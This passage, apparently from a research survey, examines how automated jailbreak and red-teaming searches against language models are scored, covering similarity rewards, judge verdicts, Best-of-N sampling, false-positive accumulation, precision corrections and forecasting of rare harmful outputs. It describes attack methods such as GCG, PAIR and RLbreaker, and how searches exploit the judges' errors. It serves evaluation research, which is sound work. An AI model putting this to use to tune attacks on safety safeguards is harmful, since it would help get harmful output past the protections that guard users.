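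In early experiments for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the attacker learned directly from the score of a single automated detector. It produced simpler attacks and more often raised the score without achieving its goal. The researchers found no significant examples of this after they switched to a varied set of language-model judges, but they had also moved from one attack goal to many, so the judges may not be the only reason for the improvement. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) calls imperfect scorers a fundamental challenge for attackers trained by reinforcement learning. It therefore checked its results with a different judge and with human raters, and they largely agreed with the automated scores.

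### Similarity to a reference answer

A program can also score a response without training a harm classifier. *RL-JACK* did this by rewarding similarity to an answer from a model without safety training. The same group describes another version, in an attack called RLbreaker, in Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *When LLM Meets DRL*. A text encoder turns the reference answer û and the target model's response u into lists of numbers, φ(û) and φ(u), that represent their meaning. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

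$$r = \frac{\phi(u)\cdot\phi(\hat u)}{\lVert\phi(u)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(\hat u)\rVert}$$

Unlike HarmSig, this signal can penalise a harmful answer to the wrong question. It can also miss good answers, because there are many ways to answer a request and the reference shows only one. Readers can use the paper's results to compare the average similarity for each attack with GPT-4's verdicts.

| Attack | Llama 2 70B: similarity, judged success | Mixtral: similarity, judged success |
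|---|---|---|
| RLbreaker | 0.80, 53% | 0.75, 100% |
| PAIR | 0.70, 1% | 0.68, 15% |
| GPTFuzzer, which changes templates at random | 0.70, 15% | 0.79, 57% |
| Cipher, which encodes the request | 0.70, 11% | 0.66, 18% |
| AutoDAN | 0.68, 15% | 0.77, 68% |
| GCG | 0.60, 7% | 0.62, 12% |

This comparison excludes RLbreaker because it trained on similarity and used GPT-4's verdicts to decide when to stop. Across the other five attacks, the squared correlation between similarity and judged success is about 0.89 on Mixtral but only 0.03 on Llama 2. Five attacks are far too few for a firm estimate, but the signal clearly worked much better on Mixtral. PAIR's responses from Llama 2 were about as similar to the references as Cipher's and GPTFuzzer's, yet almost none succeeded. This is probably because a refusal or safety lecture discusses the same subject as the harmful answer, and the encoder weights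 the subject heavily.

Two older measures that compare the words in two texts, ROUGE and METEOR, did surprisingly well in a larger test. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used about 3,500 responses to check whether nearly 20 scoring methods would rank harmful responses above safe, irrelevant or useless ones. ROUGE and METEOR beat the language-model judges, which tended to overrate responses that agreed to help but contained nothing useful. The best existing method still scored only 0.823 out of 1. Each request in the test came with a carefully chosen reference answer, which a red-teamer may not have. The responses were also fixed, so the test doesn't show how accurate these measures would remain in a search that tried to raise their scores.

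#### Dense and sparse versions

A dense reward is the similarity itself, while a sparse reward is 1 when similarity passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) compared the two on four small open models in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, using a threshold of 0.7.

| Target model | Plain requests | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
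| Llama 3.2 1B | 14% | 32% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16% | 63% | 46% |
| Tiny-aya | 39% | 59% | 49% |

These percentages count responses that had a similarity of at least 0.7 and contained no refusal words, not responses judged harmful. The sparse reward was very close to this measure, which may explain part of its lead on Qwen and Tiny-aya. The threshold is also a doubtful sign of harm, since PAIR's responses from Llama 2 70B averaged 0.70 in the earlier paper and almost all failed. Mohammedalamen and his co-authors acknowledge that some of the reference answers may have been refusals.

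The researchers suggest that a sparse reward, like refusal matching, gives a program too little to learn from on models that refuse often, while a dense reward can mislead it on easier models. The results for plain requests give this explanation little support, because those requests succeeded less often on Qwen than on the larger Llama model, although the intervals overlap. A second experiment supports it more strongly. The researchers added safety classifiers that blocked harmful prompts and responses. Successes were then harder to find, and the dense reward did better in every combination they tried.

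## Using the judge itself as the search signal

Every signal discussed so far replaces a judge's verdict on the full response with something that takes less compute. Some testers can now judge millions of responses, so they could drop the proxy and have the search optimise the verdict directly. But a search can raise the verdict without finding more harm, because the verdict is also a proxy for what people would say about the response.

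Let h be the share of responses that are truly harmful, r the judge's recall, and f its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless responses that it flags. The judge then flags a share of all responses equal to

$$a = r h + f(1-h)$$

A search that raises a may have raised h, as the tester wants, but it may instead have raised f by finding harmless responses that the judge mistakes for harmful ones, or r by making harm easier to recognise. The verdict meets the full-capture condition only if r and f stay the same throughout the search. However, r and f are usually measured on validation responses that were not selected by a search for scoring highly with that judge.

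### Optimising the verdict, or sampling until the judge flags something

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, optimised the verdict directly. For a prompt x, their program maximises the expected score of the responses y that the target model might give:

$$\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[J(y)\big]$$

J(y) compares the HarmBench classifier's probability of answering "yes" with its probability of giving the most likely other answer. If J were a perfectly accurate probability of harm, the objective would equal the chance that a response to x is harmful. In practice, J was almost always close to 0 or 1, which gave the search little guidance. The program therefore also scored the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each response.

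They tried this objective with two optimisers, GCG and PGD. The table compares it with the usual objective, the likelihood that the model's reply opens by agreeing to the request.

| Target model | GCG: opening, judge's score | PGD: opening, judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63%, 87% | 54%, 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32%, 56% | 17%, 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35%, 73% | 57%, 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86%, 95% | 87%, 94% |

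With GCG, the same classifier guided the search and produced the reported success rates, which HarmBench's rules forbid. With PGD, HarmBench's second classifier guided the search and the main one produced the reported results. The new objective still did better on every model, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on using the same classifier for search and evaluation. The advantage was much smaller than with GCG on the two Llama models, but the optimisers differ in too many ways to attribute that to the change of judge. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's flaws affect their objective, though they saw no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples.

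Stronger evidence comes from *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, which trained an attacker on StrongREJECT scores. Across eight targets, some with extra defences, training raised the average success rate on new requests from 37% to 70% as scored by StrongREJECT, but only from 60% to 70% as scored by the HarmBench classifier, which wasn't used in training. The HarmBench rate started higher and had less room to rise, so the difference between the two gains doesn't directly measure false successes. One of the researchers also labelled flagged responses without knowing which attack or defence had produced them, and a clear gain remained after correction for the judge's errors. Optimising for a judge's scores can therefore find more real harm, but those scores may overstate the increase.

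Some researchers still use one judge to steer the search, stop it and report the result. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) do this in *ContextualJailbreak* with a harm score from 0 to 5. They report success on 90% to 100% of requests, depending on the target model, and leave human checks to future work. They argue that comparisons with other attacks are consistent because the same judge scored them all. But only their method selects prompts by that judge's scores, so it has more opportunity to benefit from the judge's mistakes.

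Best-of-N uses the judge's verdict only to decide when to stop. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) sent up to 10,000 random variations of each request to a target model and stopped when a judge flagged a response. It reported success on 89% of 159 requests to GPT-4o and 78% of the same requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The verdicts don't influence which variation comes next, so the search can't adapt to the judge's errors. But one false positive among up to 10,000 responses is enough to count a request as a success.

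### How repetition produces false successes

False alarms accumulate here as they do with refusal matching, but over far more responses. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 harmless responses is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 10,000 responses it is above 99.99%, so a target model that never produced anything harmful would appear to fail on nearly every request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured a false-positive rate of 2.3% for its own evaluator. That rate looks low for a test with one response per request, but it makes a false success more likely than not after 30 harmless responses.

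A measured success rate that rises with more samples is weak evidence of real harm, because false positives alone would make it rise. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models how Best-of-N success grows over about 10,000 attempts, warns that its absolute success rates depend on the judge and do not measure how often humans would judge the outputs harmful.

False positives matter most when the target model is safe. The judge's precision is

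$$p = \frac{r h}{r h + f(1-h)}$$

With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it changes like this:

| Truly harmful responses | Flagged responses that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. A tester who measures its precision on a weak model and applies that precision to a strong one will greatly overstate how often the strong model fails.

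#### When the errors are correlated

The 63% figure assumes that every harmless response is equally likely to mislead the judge. A real judge probably errs more on some requests than others, perhaps because harmless discussion of some subjects looks like help with a crime. The next table keeps the average false-positive rate at 0.1% and the number of harmless responses at 1,000 per request, but concentrates the errors in fewer requests.

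| Where the errors fall | Requests with a false success | False flags in each of those requests |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all requests | 63% | 1.6 |
| In a tenth of requests | 10% | 10 |
| In a hundredth of requests | 1% | 100 |

Clustering reduces the number of false successes but makes each one harder to detect. If the judge has flagged 100 harmless responses to the same request, drawing a few more flagged responses as a check will only repeat the mistake.

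Repeated responses have a similar effect, since 1,000 copies of one answer give the judge only one real chance to err. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a Best-of-N result is meaningful only if the attempts differ, and recommends reporting the share of distinct responses. That share was 97% to 100% in its main experiments. But two differently worded responses can still mislead a judge for the same reason.

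A search that learns from the judge's verdicts can make clustering much worse, because each false success draws the search towards responses that the judge often misclassifies. The false-positive rate may be far higher at the end of the search than at the start.

There is little data on judges' real error rates over many samples. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the Qwen3 judge counted 25 of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 as successful after 100 responses each, while an author's informal reading found successes on about 21. If the judge caught all 21, it wrongly counted 4 of the other 29. If its errors are independent, its false-positive rate is about 0.15% per response, close to the rate in the example above. At that rate, after 1,000 responses per request, the judge would wrongly count about 77% of the requests that had no real success. This estimate is very rough because it rests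 on only four disagreements and a manual check with no formal criterion.

### What people found among flagged responses

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, carried out the largest human check of judges on attack results. They used 100 HarmBench requests, four attacks (GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, Best-of-N and PAIR), plain requests as a baseline, and four open target models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected human labels in these steps:

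1. They scored every response with StrongREJECT and kept those above 0.5.
2. People rated a sample of the flagged responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3, for partial compliance, was enough to count as harmful, even if the instructions would not work.
3. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: AEGIS, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

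The paper gives the total number of labels as 6,642 in its abstract but 6,442 in its introduction. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272, which adds up to 6,642. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts are consistent with its statement that there are fewer responses at each higher level of harm.

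People therefore judged only about 22% of the flagged responses harmful, much lower than the 54% to 59% that Beyer and colleagues found in their smaller check of responses that StrongREJECT had scored as harmful. The two studies used different mixtures of attacks and target models, so StrongREJECT may not have a single precision that a tester can look up.

To test the other judges, Schwinn and colleagues selected 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of attack and model, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges averaged 57% accuracy according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. The HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's.

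A different threshold would not have helped much, because JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's responses ranged from 0.48 for REINFORCE-GCG to 0.64 for GCG. These results cover one judge and one target model, and the paper reports that responses from larger models tended to be easier to judge.

#### Flat harm during a search

Schwinn and colleagues also tracked the attacks step by step. The human harm ratings stayed roughly flat, and the responses didn't become easier to judge. The researchers conclude that attacks don't consistently make responses more harmful.

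This applies only to flagged responses, because people didn't label any others. Suppose an attack raises the share of responses that are flagged from 5% to 50%, and 22% of flagged responses are harmful both before and after. The harmful responses found this way rise from about 1% to 11% of all responses, although the average rating of the flagged responses doesn't change. The paper's appendix gives a similar explanation, that attacks mainly break down refusal and that the filter had already removed most refusals. If precision is steady, the signal can still guide the search even when precision is low, as with the nearly constant harmful share of non-refusals that Beyer and colleagues found under GCG. However, the tester can't count every flagged response as a success.

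### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

The paper's claim that judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial safety evaluations is too broad, because the filter removed the responses that are easiest to judge. Suppose an attack produces 900 refusals, 50 harmful answers and 50 harmless answers that look harmful. A judge that recognises every refusal and guesses on the rest is 95% accurate overall, with an AUROC of about 0.97. On the 100 responses that aren't refusals, the same judge is 50% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.5.

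Other studies labelled different kinds of responses and found much better agreement with people.

| Study | Responses that people labelled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues | Flagged by StrongREJECT, then balanced | Four judges: 53% or 57% accurate on average |
| Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | 596 responses from many attacks and models, 45% of them harmful | HarmBench classifier: 90% accurate |
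| *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* | 400 responses from five attacks, including refusals | StrongREJECT: 89.5% accurate |
| The same | 330 non-refusals from GPT-4o mini, 22% of them harmful | StrongREJECT: 93.0% accurate |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 400 responses, half of them flagged by its evaluator | Flagged 2.3% of harmless responses, missed 23.6% of harmful ones |

The fourth row shows that removing refusals doesn't by itself reduce a judge's performance to chance. Calling every response harmless would have been 78% accurate on that set, but StrongREJECT did much better, and its accuracy and F1 score imply a precision of about 81%. This test differed from Schwinn and colleagues' test in several ways. Nobody had selected the responses by an earlier verdict. They all came from one fairly capable model, while Schwinn and colleagues used mostly smaller target models,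 whose responses under attack may be less coherent. A 27-billion-parameter model applied StrongREJECT's rubric, while Schwinn and colleagues used a small fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT.

Selecting responses by an earlier judge's verdict may matter most. StrongREJECT had already wrongly scored every harmless response in their set as harmful, so each one probably had some feature that makes harmless text look harmful. Other judges are likely to respond to the same feature. Accuracy on this set is therefore a poor guide to how judges handle all the responses in an attack, but it is relevant to a tester who wants a second judge to check what a search has found. Even for that task, the result doesn't always hold. In ECHO's human check, the HarmBench classifier agreed with each of two people on more than 90% of the responses that HarmSig had ranked first.

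### Correcting the success rate

The simplest correction is to multiply the attack success rate by the judge's precision. If a judge flags responses to 80% of requests as harmful but only a quarter of those responses are, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction doesn't apply to the rates published by Hughes and colleagues, who read every flagged response and removed the false successes, though they counted relevant but incomplete information as a success.

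A simple multiplication is too harsh when the judge has flagged several responses to the same request, since only one needs to be harmful. If it flagged K responses and each has an independent chance p of being harmful, the chance that the attack really worked on that request is

$$1-(1-p)^{K}$$

If the judge's precision is 22%, one flagged response gives 22% confidence in a real success, five give 71% confidence that at least one is real, and 13 give 96%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend continuing the search after the first flagged response. Averaging this confidence over all requests gives a better corrected success rate.

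Collecting several flagged responses per request works only if the judge's errors are independent. A precision of 22% could also mean that all flagged responses are harmful for 22% of requests and none are for the rest. Thirteen flagged responses to a request would then give no more confidence than one. A tester can check this by having people label several flagged responses to each of a few requests. If the labels for a request nearly always match, collecting more flagged responses won't help.

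The tester also has to measure precision for each attack and target model. The paper that trained an attacker on StrongREJECT scores did this for a model defended by Circuit Breaker, the defence whose gibberish had misled Llama Guard. For the untrained version of the attack, StrongREJECT gave a success rate of 36.7%, but the rate fell to 11.7% when people labelled all 65 flagged responses.

#### When a judge misses harm

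Correcting for precision removes false successes but can't recover harmful responses the judge missed. Gao measured both errors on the HarmBench validation set against the majority vote of three people. The last two columns are calculated from Gao's reported precision and recall, counting each response as one attempt.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it gives | After multiplying by precision |
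|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with instructions | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with instructions | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with instructions | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

The human labels give a rate of 45%. The correction brings the HarmBench classifier's estimate almost exactly to this figure, but it moves Phi-3.5-mini's estimate further away and barely changes those of the two Qwen models. One judge had 94% precision but found barely a sixth of the harm.

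The three prompted judges are small, older models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so these results don't apply to today's best judges. The classifier had an advantage because the HarmBench team built this set to validate it. Its recall was 97% on that set but 56% on the GCG responses in Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight evaluators. Gao also showed that someone can change a judge's verdict without removing the harm from the response.

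A full correction uses both error rates, by solving the first equation in this section for h:

$$h = \frac{a-f}{r-f}$$

This gives the share of harmful responses, not the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response. The estimate is also very sensitive to f when harm is rare. Suppose a judge with 90% recall flags 2% of responses. If its false-positive rate is 1%, the true rate of harm is about 1.1%. If the false-positive rate is 1.9%, the true rate is about 0.1%. Telling these cases apart would require humans to label well over a thousand harmless responses, including ones that the judge didn't flag.

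### Easier requests, judge panels and human review

Schwinn and colleagues also looked for requests on which judges make fewer mistakes. They ranked their 100 requests by the judges' average accuracy and kept the top 41 as a benchmark called ReliableBench. Average accuracy on these was still only 70%, and it may be lower on new data because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to calculate the accuracy. The benchmark could help researchers compare attacks, but a developer who needs to know whether a model will assist with a certain crime has to test for it even if judges are less accurate on it.

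Another option is to require several judges to agree, but the judges' errors were far from independent. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that the other three had all misjudged. If errors were independent, three judges that each wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless responses would all flag only one harmless response in a billion. Averaging the judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. StrongREJECT had already flagged all these responses, which probably made shared errors more common than in an ordinary sample. A panel may therefore do better when it judges every response from the start than when it rechecks responses that one judge has flagged.

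People can also read the responses a search finally submits. Best-of-N stops at the first flagged response, so 159 requests produce at most 159 responses to read for each target model. Rating them would cost about $290 at the price Souly and colleagues paid for five ratings of each response. Hughes and colleagues also automatically rejected common kinds of false positive, such as responses of 50 words or fewer and responses that mostly restated the request, which reduced the number of searches that ended too early.

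Human review doesn't make up for stopping the search early, though. When Hughes and colleagues rejected a flagged response, they counted the request as unsolved, even though the program hadn't used all 10,000 of its attempts. As a result, the measured attack success rates for some models levelled off at high numbers of samples, which made those models look more resistant than they may have been. To avoid this, the program would have to resume the search whenever a person rejects a response.

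## Cheap attacks as predictors of costly ones

Sometimes a red team needs to compare models instead of prompts. A developer with 20 versions of a model may want to know which is easiest to attack, but can't run a full search on each. A cheap test would help if the models that do badly on it also do badly under expensive attacks. This is like trial-level association, except that each pair of results comes from a model instead of a trial.

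### Three cheap tests and 727 attack prompts

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, collected such pairs for 33 open models, nearly all with under 10 billion parameters. They tried three cheap tests:

- **Plain requests.** The tester sends each harmful request unaltered and judges one response.
- **Prefilling.** The tester forces the model to start with an agreeable opening and judges how it continues.
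- **Embedding-space attacks.** The program adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, instead of its words. This is fast, but nobody could type the result into a chat window.

The compute-intensive attack combined six methods, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. It tried every candidate prompt, including those from intermediate steps, which gave 727 prompts for each of 300 requests. A request counted as solved if at least one of its 727 prompts produced a response that both the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 flagged as harmful.

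The six attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end processor, compared with about one second for a plain or prefilled request and five seconds for an embedding-space attack. Testing one model on all 300 requests would therefore take about 144 hours with the six attacks and five minutes with plain requests.

The paper's headline correlations with the attacks' success rates are 0.87 (linear) and 0.94 (rank). In the workshop version, Beyer and colleagues give 0.86 and 0.97. A linear correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while a rank correlation measures only how closely the two results agree on the order of the models. The two headline figures come from different tests. The 0.94 is for plain requests, which fit a straight line poorly, so the 0.87 must come from embedding-space attacks. The other two tests had rank correlations of 0.79 and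 0.90.

Kendall's τ, another rank measure in the paper, is 0.83 for plain requests. This means that, ignoring ties, about 92% of model pairs are in the same order under plain requests as under the attacks.

### How a test that rarely succeeds can rank models

Plain requests succeeded less than 5% of the time on most models. The exceptions were models so weak that the combined attacks succeeded on nearly every request. A test can still rank models well with success rates below 5%, as long as the rates differ in the right order.

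Suppose each of the 727 attack prompts has the same independent chance of working on a request:

| Chance per prompt | Chance that at least one of 727 works |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 52% |
| 0.5% | 97% |
| 5% | Almost 100% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the relationship is far from linear. Nearly all of the difference in the second column comes from chances below 0.5%. Plain requests aren't attack prompts, but these results are what we would expect if weak refusals raise the success rates of both.

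*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern without using any attacks. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five models and compared sampling one response per request with sampling 10,000.

| Target model | Requests with a harmful response: one response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
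| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

One response per request gave the same order as 10,000, apart from the tie. But the order of the last four models depends on only five, five, three and one harmful responses. The order of similar models can also change with the number of responses. Llama 8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen until there were about 1,000 responses per request. An automated judge assessed every response, so false alarms probably account for some of the rise in harmful results as the number of responses grew.

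A test with too few requests will often find no successes against a safe model. If plain requests succeed 1% of the time, a test with 50 requests has a 61% chance of finding none, compared with 5% for 300. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests ranked models better than the other tests only when there were at least 50 of them. At a success rate of 0.1%, even 300 requests would find nothing 74% of the time, so safer models will need much larger tests.

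### What the correlations support

Many of the 33 models are closely related, so they provide much weaker evidence about a model from a new family than 33 independent models would. The paper lists 24 public models, of which eight descend from Mistral, eight from Llama 3, three from Llama 2, three from Phi, and one each from Gemma 2 and Qwen. The other nine are checkpoints that the researchers made by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, so about half of the 33 belong to the Llama 3 family. If all 33 were independent, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.94 would be roughly 0.88 to 0.97. With six independent cases, one for each family, it would be 0.54 to 0.99.

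One outlier probably doesn't explain the linear correlation of 0.87. If the other 32 models showed no relationship, the outlier would have to lie about 15 standard deviations away from them on both measures to produce that correlation, which is seldom possible with percentages. An extreme model can also lower the linear correlation. In the table from Angell and colleagues, it is 0.76 with all five models but 0.93 without Llama 3.2 1B, which has almost reached the ceiling. Still, the best check would be to recompute the correlations with single models or whole families left out, and Beyer and colleagues don't report those results.

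The same two judges scored the cheap tests and the attacks. If they wrongly flag one model's responses more often than another's, that model's success rates will rise on both, and the cheap tests will seem to predict more than they do.

Other evidence suggests that the security ranking of models doesn't depend heavily on the strength of the attacks. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) ranked models used in AI agents by security and found that the order changed little without the attacks that had scored above 0.75 on at least one model.

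A predictor should also beat a simple guess, such as assuming that a new model will resemble the last one in its family. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) made this comparison for a different outcome, how often a released model misbehaves in real use. Replaying real conversations through the new model gave better estimates than deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. Overall, though, it was no better than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's.

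#### Defences aimed at the cheap test

A developer could train a model to refuse only plain requests. The success rate of plain requests would then fall to zero while disguised requests worked as well as before, so the first rate would no longer predict the second.

One defence in the experiment, continuous adversarial training, creates a mild version of this problem because it attacks the model in embedding space during training, much as one of the proxy tests does. All three tests still correlated highly with the attacks across checkpoints of Llama 3 8B trained this way, but Beyer and colleagues compared only four checkpoints. The defence's developers wanted general resistance to attacks, and someone who only wanted a good score on the proxy test could weaken the correlation more.

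Weak tests can also exaggerate the benefit of a defence. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes a model that scores how well documents match a search query. Training it against simple manipulations seemed to reduce attack success much more for attackers with small budgets than for those with large ones.

### Ranking models and ranking prompts

A test that ranks models well may be useless in a search for harmful responses, which has to compare different prompts to one model. Suppose asking plainly works for 2% of harmful requests to one model and 6% to another, while resource-intensive attacks work for 40% and 80%. Asking plainly correctly identifies the second model as more vulnerable. But out of 100 requests to the first model, it finds at most 2 of the 40 that the attacks can solve, and it gives the other 98 the same score of zero. It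 also can't help a program choose between 1,000 rewordings of one request, because the result for the plain request is the same whichever rewording the program tries.

Another reason for the difference is that a model's score averages over hundreds of requests, which cancels out much of the luck in individual responses, while a prompt's score may depend on a single response. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that attack success rates can drop sharply when researchers test each prompt up to ten times and apply a stricter standard, because some prompts had passed only by chance.

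The wording of a request also has large effects that don't show up in a model's average. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and the chance of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Knowing that Phi-4 is safer than Llama 3.1 8B would not help a program find that rewording.

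Researchers can validate a measure for ranking prompts only by testing it on prompts. *SALMAN* (2025) divides prompts into ten groups according to a measure of how stable a model is around them. Attacks succeeded less often in each more stable group, and AutoDAN needed fewer steps on the unstable prompts. These results support using the measure to choose where to start an attack, but not yet to guide a search that tries to raise the measure's value.

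### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A cheap measurement can also predict how one model will behave over far more queries than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, extrapolate from a sample of a few hundred queries:

1. For each query, they calculate the probability p that the model produces a particular unwanted output. This can be informative even if the output never appears in testing.
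2. They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

4. They extend the line to find the score that one query in n exceeds, then convert it back into a probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

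Suppose the line shows that one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. Each further tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the exponent by two-thirds:

| One query in | Has at least this chance of the output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 computer-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% across a wider range of sample sizes. The average error across that wider range was a factor of about 50, which implies that the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.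 The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one exact sentence, which a program can calculate without generating a response. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for an informative keyword. Those forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they covered at most 10,000 queries. A keyword is also weaker evidence of harm than a judge's verdict.

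The method assumes that the sample and the later queries come from the same source. It doesn't predict what an automated search will find, because a search changes its prompts in response to results. Jones and colleagues list attackers who adapt as a case they haven't studied.

#### Tests of the forecasts in 2026

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the forecasts were typically too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst size, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

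They identify two assumptions that can fail, namely that the line stays straight well beyond the sample and that the sample contains the kinds of query that cause the highest risk. In one test they constructed, prompts written by GCG were 0.32% of the total. A sample of 44 prompts would contain none of them about 87% of the time, and the other prompts would give no indication of how dangerous the GCG prompts were.

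The forecasts for the 11 models also used only 44 prompts each, fewer than the smallest sample that Jones and colleagues used. Schwarzer and Niekum used samples of 5,000 and found that forecasts were too high on average for most of the scores they tried, including one for offensive openings. Forecasts can therefore be too high or too low, so a tester can't correct them by adding a fixed margin.

Angell and colleagues used a judge's verdict on sampled responses instead of the exact sentence. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into two groups, and estimates from the first group, with 30% of the requests, accurately predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. This was an easier test, because rewordings of the same request could fall in both groups and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

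### Where to spend the costly search

These measures are most useful for deciding which models to examine first. Running the six attacks on 20 versions of a model would take about 2,900 processor-hours at the speeds that Beyer and colleagues report. Plain requests to all 20 would take less than two hours, and attacking the five most promising versions would take about 720 more. A high success rate with plain requests is already a serious finding, so a developer can reject versions that have one without a long search. A rate of zero doesn't show that a version is safe, and the versions closest to zero are the hardest to rank, so the developer should attack several of them.

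Choosing categories of request is harder, because each category has fewer examples. With 30 requests and a 1% success rate, sampling one response per request would find no successes 74% of the time. The tester could sample more responses to each request. With access to the model's weights, the tester could also use the method of Angell and colleagues, which samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. The results would show which categories produce harm without an attack, but nobody has shown that attacks work better on those categories.

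A short run of the same attack may be a better guide. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) used 50 attempts per request to predict success rates after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 14.1 points for a simpler method. A red team could use such forecasts to decide which models need the full 1,000 attempts.

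Jones and colleagues also tested whether forecasts could help choose the model that writes the attack prompts. The red team could buy many prompts from a cheaper model or fewer from a more expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better more often. When one option was more than 100 times better than the other, the figure for the forecasts rose to 79%. For now, the forecasts are useful mainly for avoiding large mistakes in spending the red team's budget.

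## What the cases share, and how to check a signal before relying on it

A tester choosing a proxy signal needs answers to five questions. Most published experiments address only one or two of them, so many cells in this table are empty or nearly empty.

| Signal | Does it predict harm for single responses? | Does raising it raise harm? | Does equal signal mean equal harm across attacks? | Does it survive more search pressure? | Does it carry over to new target models? |
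|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing refusal phrases | Fairly well | Under GCG, up to a ceiling | No | No, false successes pile up | No |
| Output length | Weakly | No better than random changes in one test | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Likelihood of an agreeable opening | Somewhat | A little | Untested for a fixed phrase | No, gains level off | No |
| Activations read for refusal or intent | Often in reverse | Barely, without a judge | Not even across system prompts | Barely tested | No |
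| Activations read for attack success | Yes, on familiar attacks | Untested | No | Untested | Untested |
| Small harm classifier (HarmSig) | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested past 1,000 responses | Yes, among open models |
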